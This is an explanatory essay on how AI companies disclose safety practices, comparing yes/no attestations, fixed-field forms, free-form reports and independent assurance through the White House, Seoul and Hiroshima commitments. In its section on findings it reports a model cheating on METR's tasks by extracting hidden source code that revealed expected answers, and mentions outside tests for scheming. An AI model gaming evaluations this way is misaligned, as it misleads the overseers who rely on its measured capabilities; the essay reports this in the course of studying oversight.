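# Yes/No Attestation and Structured Evidence in Voluntary AI Safety Disclosures

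## What separates a yes/no attestation from structured evidence?

In voluntary AI safety disclosures, AI companies report on safety promises that no law required them to make. These promises include protecting models from theft and testing them for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Some companies sign a statement, some tick boxes on a questionnaire, some publish long documents in their own format, and some fill in a form designed by someone else. The format affects how much outsiders can learn about whether a company kept its promises.

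An attestation is a company's formal statement that it meets a requirement. In a yes/no attestation, the company gives only the answer (yes, no, not applicable, or a signature), without the supporting facts. Structured evidence is disclosure in set fields, each for a particular fact that bears on whether the company meets the requirement, such as a method, number, date or document. In a free-form report, the company chooses the contents, order and level of detail. Assurance is the examination of a disclosure by someone independent of the company.

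The differences are clearest when the same promise is presented in both formats, such as "We have outsiders test our models for dangerous capabilities before release."

### One promise in six formats

The simplest format is a signature on a pledge, like the ones companies gave to the White House commitments of 2023. A reader learns that the company was willing to sign on a certain date, but not whether any test has taken place since.

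A yes/no answer at least concerns something that has or hasn't happened. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, turned nearly the same promise into a survey question. It asked companies whether they had commissioned independent organisations, with no financial or governance ties to them, to test a particular model before public release. xAI, the developer of Grok, answered no, while OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI answered yes. In the November round, the Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded a yes from xAI as well. xAI may have changed its practice, or the two answers may have concerned different models, but the answers alone don't show which.

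OpenAI and Zhipu both answered yes in July, but their optional comments show that they meant different things. OpenAI listed the US and UK government institutes, METR (a non-profit that measures what AI models can do), Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, and described what each had tested. Zhipu wrote that it intended to share its model with certain independent organisations and preferred not to name them. Zhipu had ticked yes for something already done, but its comment described a plan. Readers know this only because Zhipu chose to comment, and a more cautious company would have left the space blank.

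A free-form report can hold far more. In its own account of external testing, OpenAI described outside assessments of GPT-5 for long-running autonomy, scheming, laboratory planning and offensive hacking, which tells a reader a good deal about what worries the company. But the company chooses which facts to report. In its answer to the Hiroshima questionnaire, reproduced in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI gave the number of outside testers for GPT-4o (more than 100), their languages (45) and their countries (29). These figures are exact, but they don't show what the testers found. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on leading models from 0 to 2 for thoroughness. The reports averaged 1.25 on what the evaluators had tested and 1.15 on how. Writers who were free to choose what to include mostly left out the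 facts a suspicious reader would ask for first, and the reports averaged 0.35 on the access and resources the evaluators had and 0.15 on how the company chose and paid them.

With fixed fields, the company no longer makes that choice. For the example promise, the fields would be who tested, which version of the model, when, for how long, with what access, and what they found. The Institute's July survey had several such fields for companies that answered yes. Zhipu reported giving an outside tester more than three weeks of continuous access with no limit on queries, while OpenAI reported more than two weeks with a cap. Zhipu ticked, among other options, one that lets testers publish without its approval once the model is out. OpenAI explained that pre-release results fall under a non-disclosure agreement or need its approval. Zhipu looks more generous on these fields, but it named no tester,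 so readers can't ask one or look for the reports that the testers are supposedly free to publish.

Fields also need a scale that readers share. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out levels of access for outside evaluators. The lowest, which it treats as the minimum under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, includes saved versions of the model, variants without the training to refuse harmful requests, the model's written-out reasoning, and the ability to turn its input and output filters on or off. Zhipu's highest level of access was an interface with the filters off, which is less than that minimum. OpenAI's highest level included a variant without refusal training.

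The field for findings is the hardest to design. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length, in hours of human work, of software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time. The model cheated often, for instance by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 when it counted cheating as success, and 71 when it excluded those attempts. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. A form with one box for "result" would have given readers a precise but misleading number. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) similarly recommends that reports of outside tests state the claim under test, the exact system, the budget, the methods for drawing out the model's best performance, and the checks for cheating and other distortions.

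The sixth format adds assurance, in which someone independent compares the entries with the contracts, logs and results, and signs the conclusion. An outside tester examines the model, whereas an assurer examines what the company has stated about the testing. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol provides a little assurance, since METR, the tester, itself confirms which versions it received and what it found. However, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result, but it told readers not to treat the exercise as "robust formal oversight".

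### Four tests of a checkable claim

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) defines verifiable claims as falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can assess using evidence and arguments. An outsider needs somewhat more, because the company may keep the evidence in its own files. A claim is checkable if a reader can say what evidence would show it false and can obtain that evidence. In practice, the reader has to identify what the claim is about, know the standard for meeting it, find the evidence, and describe a finding that would contradict it.

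The phrase "our models" is too vague for an attestation, because a company may release many versions and have outsiders test only one. Even careful testers can leave the version unclear. After METR published its evaluation of GPT-5, Sato, who works there, confirmed in a forum reply that the variant tested was gpt-5-thinking and agreed that it would be good to specify this. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, calls for the exact version and the safeguards active during the test.

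The standard in the example promise depends on the meaning of "outsiders". METR takes no payment for its evaluations. OpenAI told the Institute that it had sometimes paid private consultants, but that payment never depended on their findings. According to the Institute's November round, Google DeepMind pays its external evaluators and lets them choose their methods, then has its own staff rate the severity of the outputs and write the reports. A company could answer "yes" under any of these arrangements, but the July question ruled out financial ties, so a strict reader might reject the two that involve payment.

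Evidence is easiest to find when the tester keeps its own records. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* includes a dated list of its evaluations, each labeled "Partnership" or "No company involvement". It lists GPT-5 as a partnership on August 7, 2025, the day OpenAI released the model, and DeepSeek-R1 as having no company involvement. If DeepSeek claimed to have arranged METR's testing of that model, a reader could quickly refute the claim by checking the list.

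Some claims are too vague for any finding to contradict. Anthropic's safety policy, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), includes a commitment to "solicit input from external experts in relevant domains". One email to one professor would satisfy it. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes its members' practices for third-party assessments with the qualifier "where appropriate". If the example promise included those two words, a missing test would no longer breach it, because the company could reply that a test was not appropriate. Such wording also costs a company less if something later goes wrong.

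| Format | Object | Standard | Evidence | Possible contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature on a pledge | Vague ("our models") | Undefined | None | Hardly any |
| Yes/no answer | Clear if the question names a model | Clear if the question defines its terms | None with the answer, unless the question points to it | Yes, if the question is narrow |
| Yes/no answer with comment | Same as for the bare answer | Same as for the bare answer | Sometimes a lead, such as a tester's name | Yes, and the comment may supply it |
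| Free-form report | Usually clear | Depends on the wording | Whatever the company includes | Depends on the wording |
| Fixed fields | Clear | Clear if the fields have definitions | Good where named testers publish | Yes, field by field |
| Fixed fields with assurance | Clear | Clear if the fields have definitions | The assurer has seen it, readers see the conclusion | Yes, and someone has looked for it |

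When a company answers only yes or no, the wording of the question alone determines how clearly the object and the standard are defined. Assurance doesn't give readers the evidence itself. They have to trust the assurer instead of the company, which may be much better but still requires trust.

### Format, assurance and obligation

People who call a disclosure worthless may mean that it is vague, unverified or voluntary. These are separate faults, and fixing one does not fix the others. OpenAI's answers to the Institute were specific, but they were also voluntary and unverified. An auditor could confirm that Anthropic does solicit input from external experts, but the statement would be no more informative than before. A legislature could require every developer in the country to tick a box, but the disclosure would still be vague.

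NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US agency for telecommunications and information policy, judges non-standard disclosure at the company's discretion less useful than standard, regular disclosure. This partly conflates discretion over whether to report with discretion over what to report. Its best example concerns what to report. Meta's documentation for its LLaMA model broke down the training data by source, with 67% from one web collection, while for LLaMA 2 the company mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data. Meta volunteered both documents. Even a voluntary template with a field for data sources would have exposed the gap.

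Specific reporting doesn't prove that the testing was good, either. McCaslin and colleagues state that their standard addresses the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the test, so a company could report a weak test flawlessly. Staufer and colleagues would give full marks to a report whose writers disclosed, and justified, having had no independent review.

Assurance also comes in degrees. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) distinguish verification (confirming whether a specific claim is true) from evaluation (measuring or analysing a system or the organisation behind it). They propose four levels of audit. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them, and at the highest, they could rule out material deception. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible and the lowest equivalent to the best current practice. "Independently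 assured" is therefore a rather vague claim unless the level is stated.

### The case for the tick box

Yes/no questions are more useful than their reputation suggests. They take little work to answer, so small developers can take part, and a reader can compare twenty companies in one column. They are also hard to evade. xAI's "no" of July 2025 is among the most informative entries in that survey, and the company probably would not have volunteered the same fact in an essay, where it could have written about something else. When the form requires a named officer's signature, a particular person has to vouch for the answer.

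The answer to a narrow yes/no question can be easier to check than a long narrative. One such question is "Can anyone download the full report of the outside test of this model version at this address?" The question specifies both the object and the standard, and a reader can check the answer by opening the link. A dead link contradicts a "yes". Ten pages on a company's philosophy of external testing may not contain one sentence that a reader could check as quickly.

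Short answers can help experts too. In its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR said OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made it more confident that its GPT-5 results were not misleading. METR had tested the model itself, though, and could weigh the answers against what it had seen. Outsiders know that the answers reassured METR, but they can't judge how thorough the questions were because, as Sato acknowledged, the public report omits the checklist's details and specific language.

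The usual complaint about yes/no questions is that they reward having a document, however poor. Lee, Perera and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible AI Question Bank*, a set of 245 mostly yes/no risk questions, concede that their format risks a "checkbox mentality" in which low-quality documents and processes pass. If the question is whether a company has an accountability framework, two pages from a template earn the same "yes" as a year of serious work. For the example promise, an afternoon with a friendly consultant counts the same as several weeks with METR. Companies also have a reason to want the credit. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), "diverse engagement with external testing" helped put OpenAI first for risk assessment.

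To remedy this, Lee and colleagues pair each question with a metric, an approach they tried out in a version for investors. For example, they pair the question of whether a company has a process for telling outsiders about serious incidents with the number of incidents it has reported to them. This is an improvement, because readers can then ask why a company with such a process has never reported an incident. But they also pair the question of whether a company has methods to measure its AI risks with the number of risk metrics it has, which the company can raise by inventing useless ones. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* contains a similar warning that overly rigid approaches to reporting may encourage gaming, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues fear that audits themselves could become a "checkbox exercise".

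So the complaint applies to any format that gives a company credit for having something, whatever its quality. The yes/no question is only the most familiar example. A more specific yes/no question removes much of the problem. A form could ask, "Did an outside tester have this version for at least three weeks, with the safety filters off, and may that tester publish without your approval?" A company that had only hired a consultant for an afternoon would have to answer no or lie.

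## Can outsiders tell whether AI companies kept the promises they signed?

A signature shows only that a company made a promise, so outsiders have to find out for themselves what the company did next. Researchers have tried to do this for two sets of AI pledges, made to the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. How much they could find out depended largely on the wording of each promise.

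### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to the eight promises in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They promised to have both staff and outsiders red-team their models, which means attacking them to find out how they fail. They also promised to share information about risks with each other and with governments, and to guard their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could use to run it. The other five promises were to reward outsiders who report flaws, make AI-generated sound and images recognisable, report publicly on what their models can and can't do, study harms to society, and build AI for problems such as cancer and climate change. Eight more companies signed in September 2023 and Apple signed in July 2024, bringing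 the total to 16.

Where a promise mentioned particular models, the July text limited it to models more powerful overall than the "current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. It is unclear whether "current" means July 2023 or the day a company releases its model. If it means the day of release, a company that always stayed slightly behind the leader would never have to test or report on its models under those promises. For the September round, the White House changed the comparison to the signing company's own most advanced model. That covered a smaller developer's next flagship, but a company with one strong model could still release weaker ones that weren't covered. Companies that signed the same eight promises therefore agreed to somewhat different things, depending on whether they signed in July or September.

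The promises also vary widely in precision. The vaguest, on harms to society, commits companies "generally" to "advancing privacy, protecting children, and working to proactively manage the risks of AI". Almost any company could probably point to something it has done under each of those headings. The most definite promise, on public reporting, commits companies to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". A reader can check whether such a report exists, although "significant" leaves some room for argument. This is the only one of the eight promises with its own reporting duty. The red-teaming promise includes disclosure of the company's procedures, but in those same reports. The companies did not agree to show anyone what they had done to keep the other six.

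### From eight promises to 480 scores

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checks all 16 signatories against the eight promises. Because the White House text does not define when a company has done enough, the paper divides each promise into two to seven yes/no indicators, using the text's own wording. There are 30 indicators in total, which gives 480 scores across the 16 companies. A company scores 1 on an indicator if its public documents are enough to show that it did what the indicator describes, and 0 otherwise.

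The researchers counted only material that a company had published by 31 December 2024, such as blog posts, technical reports and usage policies. They excluded leaks, news stories and other people's analyses. They collected the main documents by hand, then used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to look for more for each company and indicator. When an indicator concerned a particular model, they scored the company's flagship.

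Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 pairs using the same documents and indicators, and gave a source and a quotation for every score. They agreed on 363 pairs, or 75.6%, and the whole team discussed the rest. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but with only two possible scores, two people guessing at random would agree about half the time. They attribute much of the disagreement to the ambiguous wording of the promises.

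The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%) and Google (77%). Apple came last with four points (13%), though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. A little of that gap comes from the scoring, because Forum membership alone earned two of the 30 points, both for sharing information. The members are also large companies that publish a lot, which gives them more chances to score in this study.

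Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and zeros for 11 of the 16. These headline figures count Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, as a zero, but the study's detailed tables give it full marks by default because, as far as the researchers know, it doesn't develop frontier models. Scoring Palantir that way raises the average by six points, to 23%, and reduces the number of zeros to ten. The same rule raised the best result, 92% for labelling AI-generated sound and images, because half the companies had no flagship model that makes such content and got the points automatically. The other half averaged 84%, which is still the highest figure for any promise. A questionnaire can include a "not applicable" answer for such cases, which a score of 0 or 1 doesn't allow.

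### One indicator, from promise to score

The indicator for external red-teaming resembles the previous section's example promise about outside testing. In the White House text, companies commit to "developing a multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed red-teaming regime" that draws on independent experts for every major release within scope. Nobody could score that commitment as written, because it doesn't specify how detailed the regime must be.

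Wang and colleagues therefore wrote criteria for external red-teaming. A company has to distinguish its external red-teaming from its internal red-teaming and describe what the outsiders did. The external part has to be a dedicated, structured exercise. A bug bounty, a standing offer to pay people who report flaws, doesn't count. Eight of the 16 companies earned the point.

| Company | What the researchers found | Score |
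|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A standing network of outside experts who red-team its models | 1 |
| Anthropic | Red-teaming with outside biosecurity experts, and a part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge | 1 |
| Cohere | A part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge | 1 |
| IBM | External red-teaming of its Granite model by another company, with no account of how it worked | 0 |
| Salesforce | Two external exercises, with too little detail to judge them | 0 |
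| Adobe | Work with outside security researchers, partly through a bug bounty | 0 |

The scores for Cohere and IBM are hard to reconcile with the promise. The Challenge, a 2023 event in which several signatories took part, came before Command R+, the 2024 model that the study lists as Cohere's flagship. The promise covers all major releases, so one event is thin evidence that Cohere kept it. IBM had another company attack the model under review but received no credit because it didn't explain how this was done. IBM may well have had its flagship tested more closely than Cohere did. Both scores follow from the criteria, which reward a company for describing its testing well enough for an outsider to recognise it.

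### What a zero means

Wang and colleagues say a zero means only that their search found no sufficient public evidence. The company may have done nothing, done the work without disclosing it, published evidence that the search missed, or described the work too vaguely. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but scored zero for internal red-teaming because the researchers found no sign that the exercises covered the subjects listed in the promise.

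The 17% for model weights means that, at the end of 2024, outsiders had no way to tell whether most of the signatories were guarding their weights. It doesn't show that most of them weren't, and companies have a reason to keep some security measures secret. Wang and colleagues add that at least one company had earned the point on each of the three security indicators, so some disclosure must be possible without giving much away to thieves.

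A score of 1 needs careful reading too. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though the researchers note that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Google got the point for reporting limitations for a short section at the end of a technical report. Wang and colleagues credited any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even when the company's other conduct worked against the promise. That is a fair way to treat vague promises, but it means a company can score highly without having done very much.

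The study comes closest to catching broken promises where companies promised to publish something, because publishing nothing is then a failure in itself. Only five of the 16 companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) earned the point for reporting safety evaluations. The others may still have kept the promise, because it covers only evaluations that a company has "conducted", and covers dangerous capabilities only as far as disclosure would be responsible. IBM and Nvidia lost the point because the safety results they published included none on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. If they had run no such tests, they had nothing to report and kept the promise as written.

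Unlike the ticked boxes in the previous section, these yes/no scores come from outsiders who looked at evidence. Wang and colleagues also published the source and reasoning behind each score, so a reader who disagrees with Cohere's score, for example, can check both.

Companies and outside graders can disagree about whether a promise was kept. Meta believes it kept its promise to share information because it publishes material about what its models can do. Wang and colleagues gave no credit for that because they read the promise as covering information that isn't already public, though Meta still got the point through the Frontier Model Forum. Salesforce credits itself with encouraging outsiders to report flaws, but the researchers found no evidence that its bug bounty covers its AI systems and scored it zero. Salesforce would presumably have ticked yes on a form it filled in about itself.

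Asking the companies directly produced similar results. Wang and colleagues recount that a year after the first signing, the journalist Melissa Heikkilä, reporting for *MIT Technology Review*, asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. She found evidence of progress on red-teaming and watermarking, but less on sharing information and public reporting. Neither exercise could establish whether the pledge had changed anything, since a company may have red-teamed its models before it signed. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest that signatories report what they have done to keep a promise about six months after making it. They single out Anthropic for a web page that lists its commitments beside its actions, but add that the page doesn't prove the actions were sufficient.

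### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the British and South Korean governments had arranged. The signatories overlap with those of the White House commitments but also include companies from China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. According to the text reproduced in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a forum post, the companies promised to develop and deploy their most advanced models "responsibly" and to show how they had done so by publishing "a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in France in February 2025. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Four more companies joined later, for a total of 20.

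Twelve of the 20 signatories have published a safety framework. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, well before it was asked to promise one. xAI published a draft on 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened.

The same list includes six signatories with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Two others had published something else. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had issued a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) also counts eight signatories without a framework, including all three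 Chinese signatories.

The number was still twelve in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies (December 2025 Update)* (2025) and in Zhu's *Silent Revision* (September 2026), 19 months after the deadline.

This check took almost no effort compared with the work behind the 480 White House scores. The promise specifies a document, a rough standard for it (it deals with severe risks) and a date. The published framework is itself the proof that a company kept the promise. Once the summit had opened, anyone could look for Mistral's framework and find none, without needing the company's files or cooperation.

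The promise to act "responsibly" gives outsiders no clear test. Suppose a signatory releases a model and criminals use it to break into a hospital's computers. The company can reply that it weighed the risk, added safeguards and made a reasonable decision. More evidence would help, but it might never settle whether the company kept its promise, because a critic and a defender who had both read every internal email might still judge the decision by different standards.

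It can be unclear whether a company kept even the easy promise, which was to publish a framework. xAI's first version was a draft, which may or may not count. Samsung's document is called a safety framework, and METR leaves it out of the twelve only because the pledge specified a framework "focused on severe risks".

A company can publish a framework and still fall short of its pledge. The Midas Project (2025), a non-profit that monitors AI companies, announced shortly after the deadline that most of the 16 original signatories had not done everything they promised. It named Mistral, which had published nothing, but also Meta and xAI, which had published frameworks. Judging whether a company has met every part of the pledge takes more interpretation than checking whether a framework exists, which is what METR's list shows. By publishing frameworks, twelve companies kept one checkable promise,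 but they also made many new commitments that are harder to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found the commitments in the frameworks vague enough that readers struggle to determine whether a company has kept them.

### Promises that change after signing

A company can revise its own framework whenever it likes, but not the text it signed in Seoul. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4. The largest change came with version 3.0 in February 2026.

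Under the earlier versions, Anthropic committed to pause unilaterally if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. According to Zhu, version 3.0 removed these commitments and separated what Anthropic commits to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if one developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the world may end up less safe.

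That argument has some force. If several companies are at a similar stage, a pause by one may only change which of them develops more advanced AI first. But competition was the most obvious reason a company might break a promise to pause, and Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors. It kept the promise only until doing so put it at a disadvantage.

The change also affects what outsiders can check. They could at least describe how Anthropic would have broken the old promise, by continuing to train stronger models without the safeguards its own policy requires. Anthropic can't break a recommendation to the industry, so outsiders have no equivalent breach to look for.

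Other companies have also made their commitments depend partly on what competitors do. OpenAI's second framework allows it to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. Google DeepMind's third lets it consider how much risk its model adds to what competitors have already released. To judge whether either company kept its word, a reader now has to assess its competitors as well.

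Anthropic openly announced the end of the pause commitment and explained it at length, so Zhu's criticism concerns the rest of the revision. Zhu compared successive versions of the frameworks, commitment by commitment, and asked whether someone who had read only the company's own account of a revision would know what had changed. Between versions 2.2 and 3.0, Zhu counted 86 substantive changes: 56 commitments that Anthropic weakened, removed or moved to another document, four that it strengthened, and 26 new ones. Anthropic's account made 28 of these changes clear, mentioned only the general type of commitment for another 31, and omitted the remaining 27. The omitted changes include dropping a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards and moving the commitments on security audits into a separate compliance document. Anthropic published a marked-up copy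 showing every edit for five other revisions, but not for this one.

The pattern extends beyond Anthropic. Zhu traced 306 substantive changes to existing commitments across seven companies, and in 75% of them the company had weakened, removed or moved the commitment. The companies also added 173 new commitments, so the frameworks weren't simply shrinking. When companies published an account of a revision, they failed to clearly identify 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. For example, OpenAI's first framework included a commitment to "continue to enable external research and government access". The second kept only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and none of the twelve items in OpenAI's list of changes mentions this. xAI published no account of any of its revisions.

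These percentages are less certain than they look. Claude models did much of the classification and all of the reliability checks, Zhu alone settled the disputed cases, and no second person classified the changes independently. Claude is Anthropic's model, and some of the documents were Anthropic's. The models often disagreed with Zhu about whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part. If partly announced changes count as announced, the share of changes that readers couldn't learn about falls from 64% to 30%. The tendency towards weaker commitments held up better, as two other Claude models found it in a sample at nearly the same rate as Zhu.

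Through all of this Anthropic has kept its Seoul promise, since it still has a published safety framework. An outsider who compares its conduct with the current version may find nothing wrong, because the commitment it would have broken is no longer there. The outsider would need the old text to notice, and companies don't always leave it in place. Zhu found nine cases in which a company had replaced a file with altered text under the same web address or version label. The compliance document that now holds Anthropic's audit commitments lists changes across four versions, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three, so nobody can check the list against them.

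## Does a shared questionnaire make AI companies' answers comparable?

Wang and colleagues had to search a different set of documents for each of the 16 White House signatories they scored. A shared questionnaire should spare outsiders that work, because every company answers the same questions in the same order. The main international example comes from the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 group of wealthy democracies started in 2023. The G7 governments wrote a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, with 11 actions such as testing for risks, investing in security and labelling AI-generated content. Companies use the questionnaire to report how they follow the code.

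### How the first version worked

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, launched the questionnaire for the G7 in February 2025 and publishes the answers in full. The first version, *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven parts: risk evaluation, security, public documentation, governance, labelling of AI content, safety research and benefits to society. A plain yes or no would answer seven of the questions as worded, but only one has a yes/no field. Companies answer the other 38 in their own words and at any length, which makes the result a free-form report with fixed headings.

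The OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* estimates that completing the framework takes three to four hours, or about five minutes a question. The equivalent estimate for a voluntary safety report on automated vehicles is 600 hours.

According to the OECD's *Frequently Asked Questions*, OECD staff check that an organisation is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links open, but they don't assess or verify the substance of the answers. The company ends its report by ticking a box to confirm that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, which is itself a yes/no attestation. The OECD can remove a company from its list of participants for giving inaccurate information or acting inconsistently with its report, but its staff don't look for such cases, so someone else would have to find them.

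### The question with a yes/no field

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft can fairly be compared because all three work on advanced models and the OECD published their reports on the same day, 15 April 2025. In question 1d, the one with the yes/no field, the OECD asked whether the organisation uses incident reports, including reports from other organisations, to help identify risks. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) and the reports of the same name from Anthropic (2025) and Microsoft (2025) all answer yes, without adding a comment.

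Yes/no answers are easy to compare but tell readers almost nothing. A company asked whether it uses incident reports could truthfully say yes if one employee read one a year, and the "report" could be a formal investigation or a newspaper article. The answer comes with no evidence, and only a finding that the company never looks at incident reports could contradict it. Japan's communications ministry, in *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), a guide for organisations new to the questionnaire, notes that most participants answered yes.

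The companies revealed more about incidents when a question required a written answer. In response to a later question, OpenAI wrote that it keeps investigation logs, reviews the root causes of significant incidents and uses the records in its security audits. Outsiders can't see those logs, but an auditor would at least know which records to request.

### One open question, three kinds of answer

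In question 1c, the OECD asked companies to describe how they test whether a model or system is fit to move beyond development. This is one of the questions on the form closest to the earlier example of a promise about outside testing, and the three companies answered it very differently.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | About 300 words | 20 words | About 500 words |
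| Test of a named model | Yes, for GPT-4o and o1 | No | No |
| Number | Yes, for testers, languages and countries | No | Yes, for users of a software tool |
| Calendar date | No | No | Yes, for the start of its red team and releases of the tool |
| Document | Two system cards and a web page | A section of its own website | A research paper |

All three companies named a document, two gave numbers, one gave dates and one named a test of a particular model. OpenAI and Microsoft each gave three of these four kinds of detail, but one company's answers are much more useful than the other's.

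OpenAI wrote that Apollo Research had tested its o1 model for scheming (secretly pursuing goals of its own) and that METR had tested it for autonomy and AI research skills, and it linked to the system card with the findings. Readers therefore know which model the claim is about and where to find evidence, and either tester could contradict OpenAI. But OpenAI didn't say in this answer what result would have kept o1 from release. Its opening sentence, about "rigorous red-teaming processes", could describe almost any developer's testing.

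Microsoft reported that PyRIT, its free tool for automated red-teaming, had more than 2,000 stars on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and that developers had copied it more than 200 times. Anyone can check those figures, but they aren't relevant to whether a Microsoft model was fit for release. The most relevant part of the answer describes an internal team, independent of the product teams, that attacks products Microsoft has designated as high risk. Microsoft didn't name any of those products, so a reader can't check whether the team missed any.

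Anthropic just referred readers to a section of its Transparency Hub, the part of its website about safety and its voluntary commitments. It did the same, with little or nothing added, for 33 of the 39 questions. The hub may well hold more evidence than either of the longer answers, and maintaining one page is more sensible than rewriting it for every questionnaire. But readers can't compare the companies using the form alone, and Anthropic can edit the hub at any time. Its page on voluntary commitments now refers to its compliance with SB 53, a California law signed five months after the filing. The OECD preserved only the link, so someone who follows it from the 2025 report reads later text.

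Answers to the form's first question, about how companies classify risks, varied in a similar way. OpenAI described two levels of dangerous capability, "High" and "Critical", and the safeguards each requires. Microsoft listed three capabilities that it tracks. Anthropic pointed to its hub. Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) opens its answer by describing its approach as scientific, informed by experts and constantly revised, as almost any developer would.

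A shared question can still get a company to address a subject that others avoid. Most White House signatories had published little about how they protect model weights. The OECD asked about this directly on the Hiroshima form, and OpenAI answered that it limits access by role, has a dedicated team for insider threats and has an independent auditor review its security at least once a year. OpenAI didn't name the auditor, but others could check its claim of an annual audit.

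### What the people who wrote the answers found difficult

Some of the variation in answers comes from the questions rather than from evasive companies. For *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) interviewed people from 11 of the 19 organisations that had filed reports by the end of April 2025. Seven of the 11 were Japanese, and the others were Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. Most interviewees had drafted the answers themselves. They spoke anonymously and as individuals, for 30 to 45 minutes.

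Many interviewees found the purpose of some questions unclear and didn't know how much detail to give. They were unsure whether the OECD was asking about a particular model or the whole company, and those whose companies both develop and use AI didn't know which role to write from. One company filed about 10 pages and another about 60. Some interviewees suggested a page limit, while others valued the vagueness because it let companies with very different kinds of AI take part.

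The companies were also writing for different readers. Ema and colleagues identify five audiences: international bodies, policymakers, business partners, the general public and the company's own staff. A report for a customer's engineers will look different from one for shareholders or students, even if both companies do the same things. Companies also used words such as "safety" and "quality" in different senses, so answers with the same wording could mean different things.

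*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a later study of 24 reports, shows how common these differences were. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and only one concentrated on models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as users of AI. About a third relied heavily on links to other pages, as Anthropic did, and about a third referred readers back to their own earlier answers.

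In June 2025 the Tokyo researchers presented their findings at a meeting attended by most of the interviewees, along with officials and academics. When the researchers showed a set of criteria and a sample ranking of the reports, some participants objected strongly. Ema and colleagues agreed with the objectors, and argue that simple rankings would discourage companies from volunteering and lead those that stayed to try to raise their scores instead of being open.

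This argument has some merit. A ranking by length or by number of specifics would put Anthropic near the bottom whatever its hub contains, and would reward Microsoft for its GitHub stars. But the framework's stated goals include the "comparability of risk mitigation measures", and once readers can compare companies, some will look worse than others. Unsurprisingly, the people who wrote the reports didn't want grades, and the study includes no interviews with customers, investors or critics who might have wanted to use a ranking.

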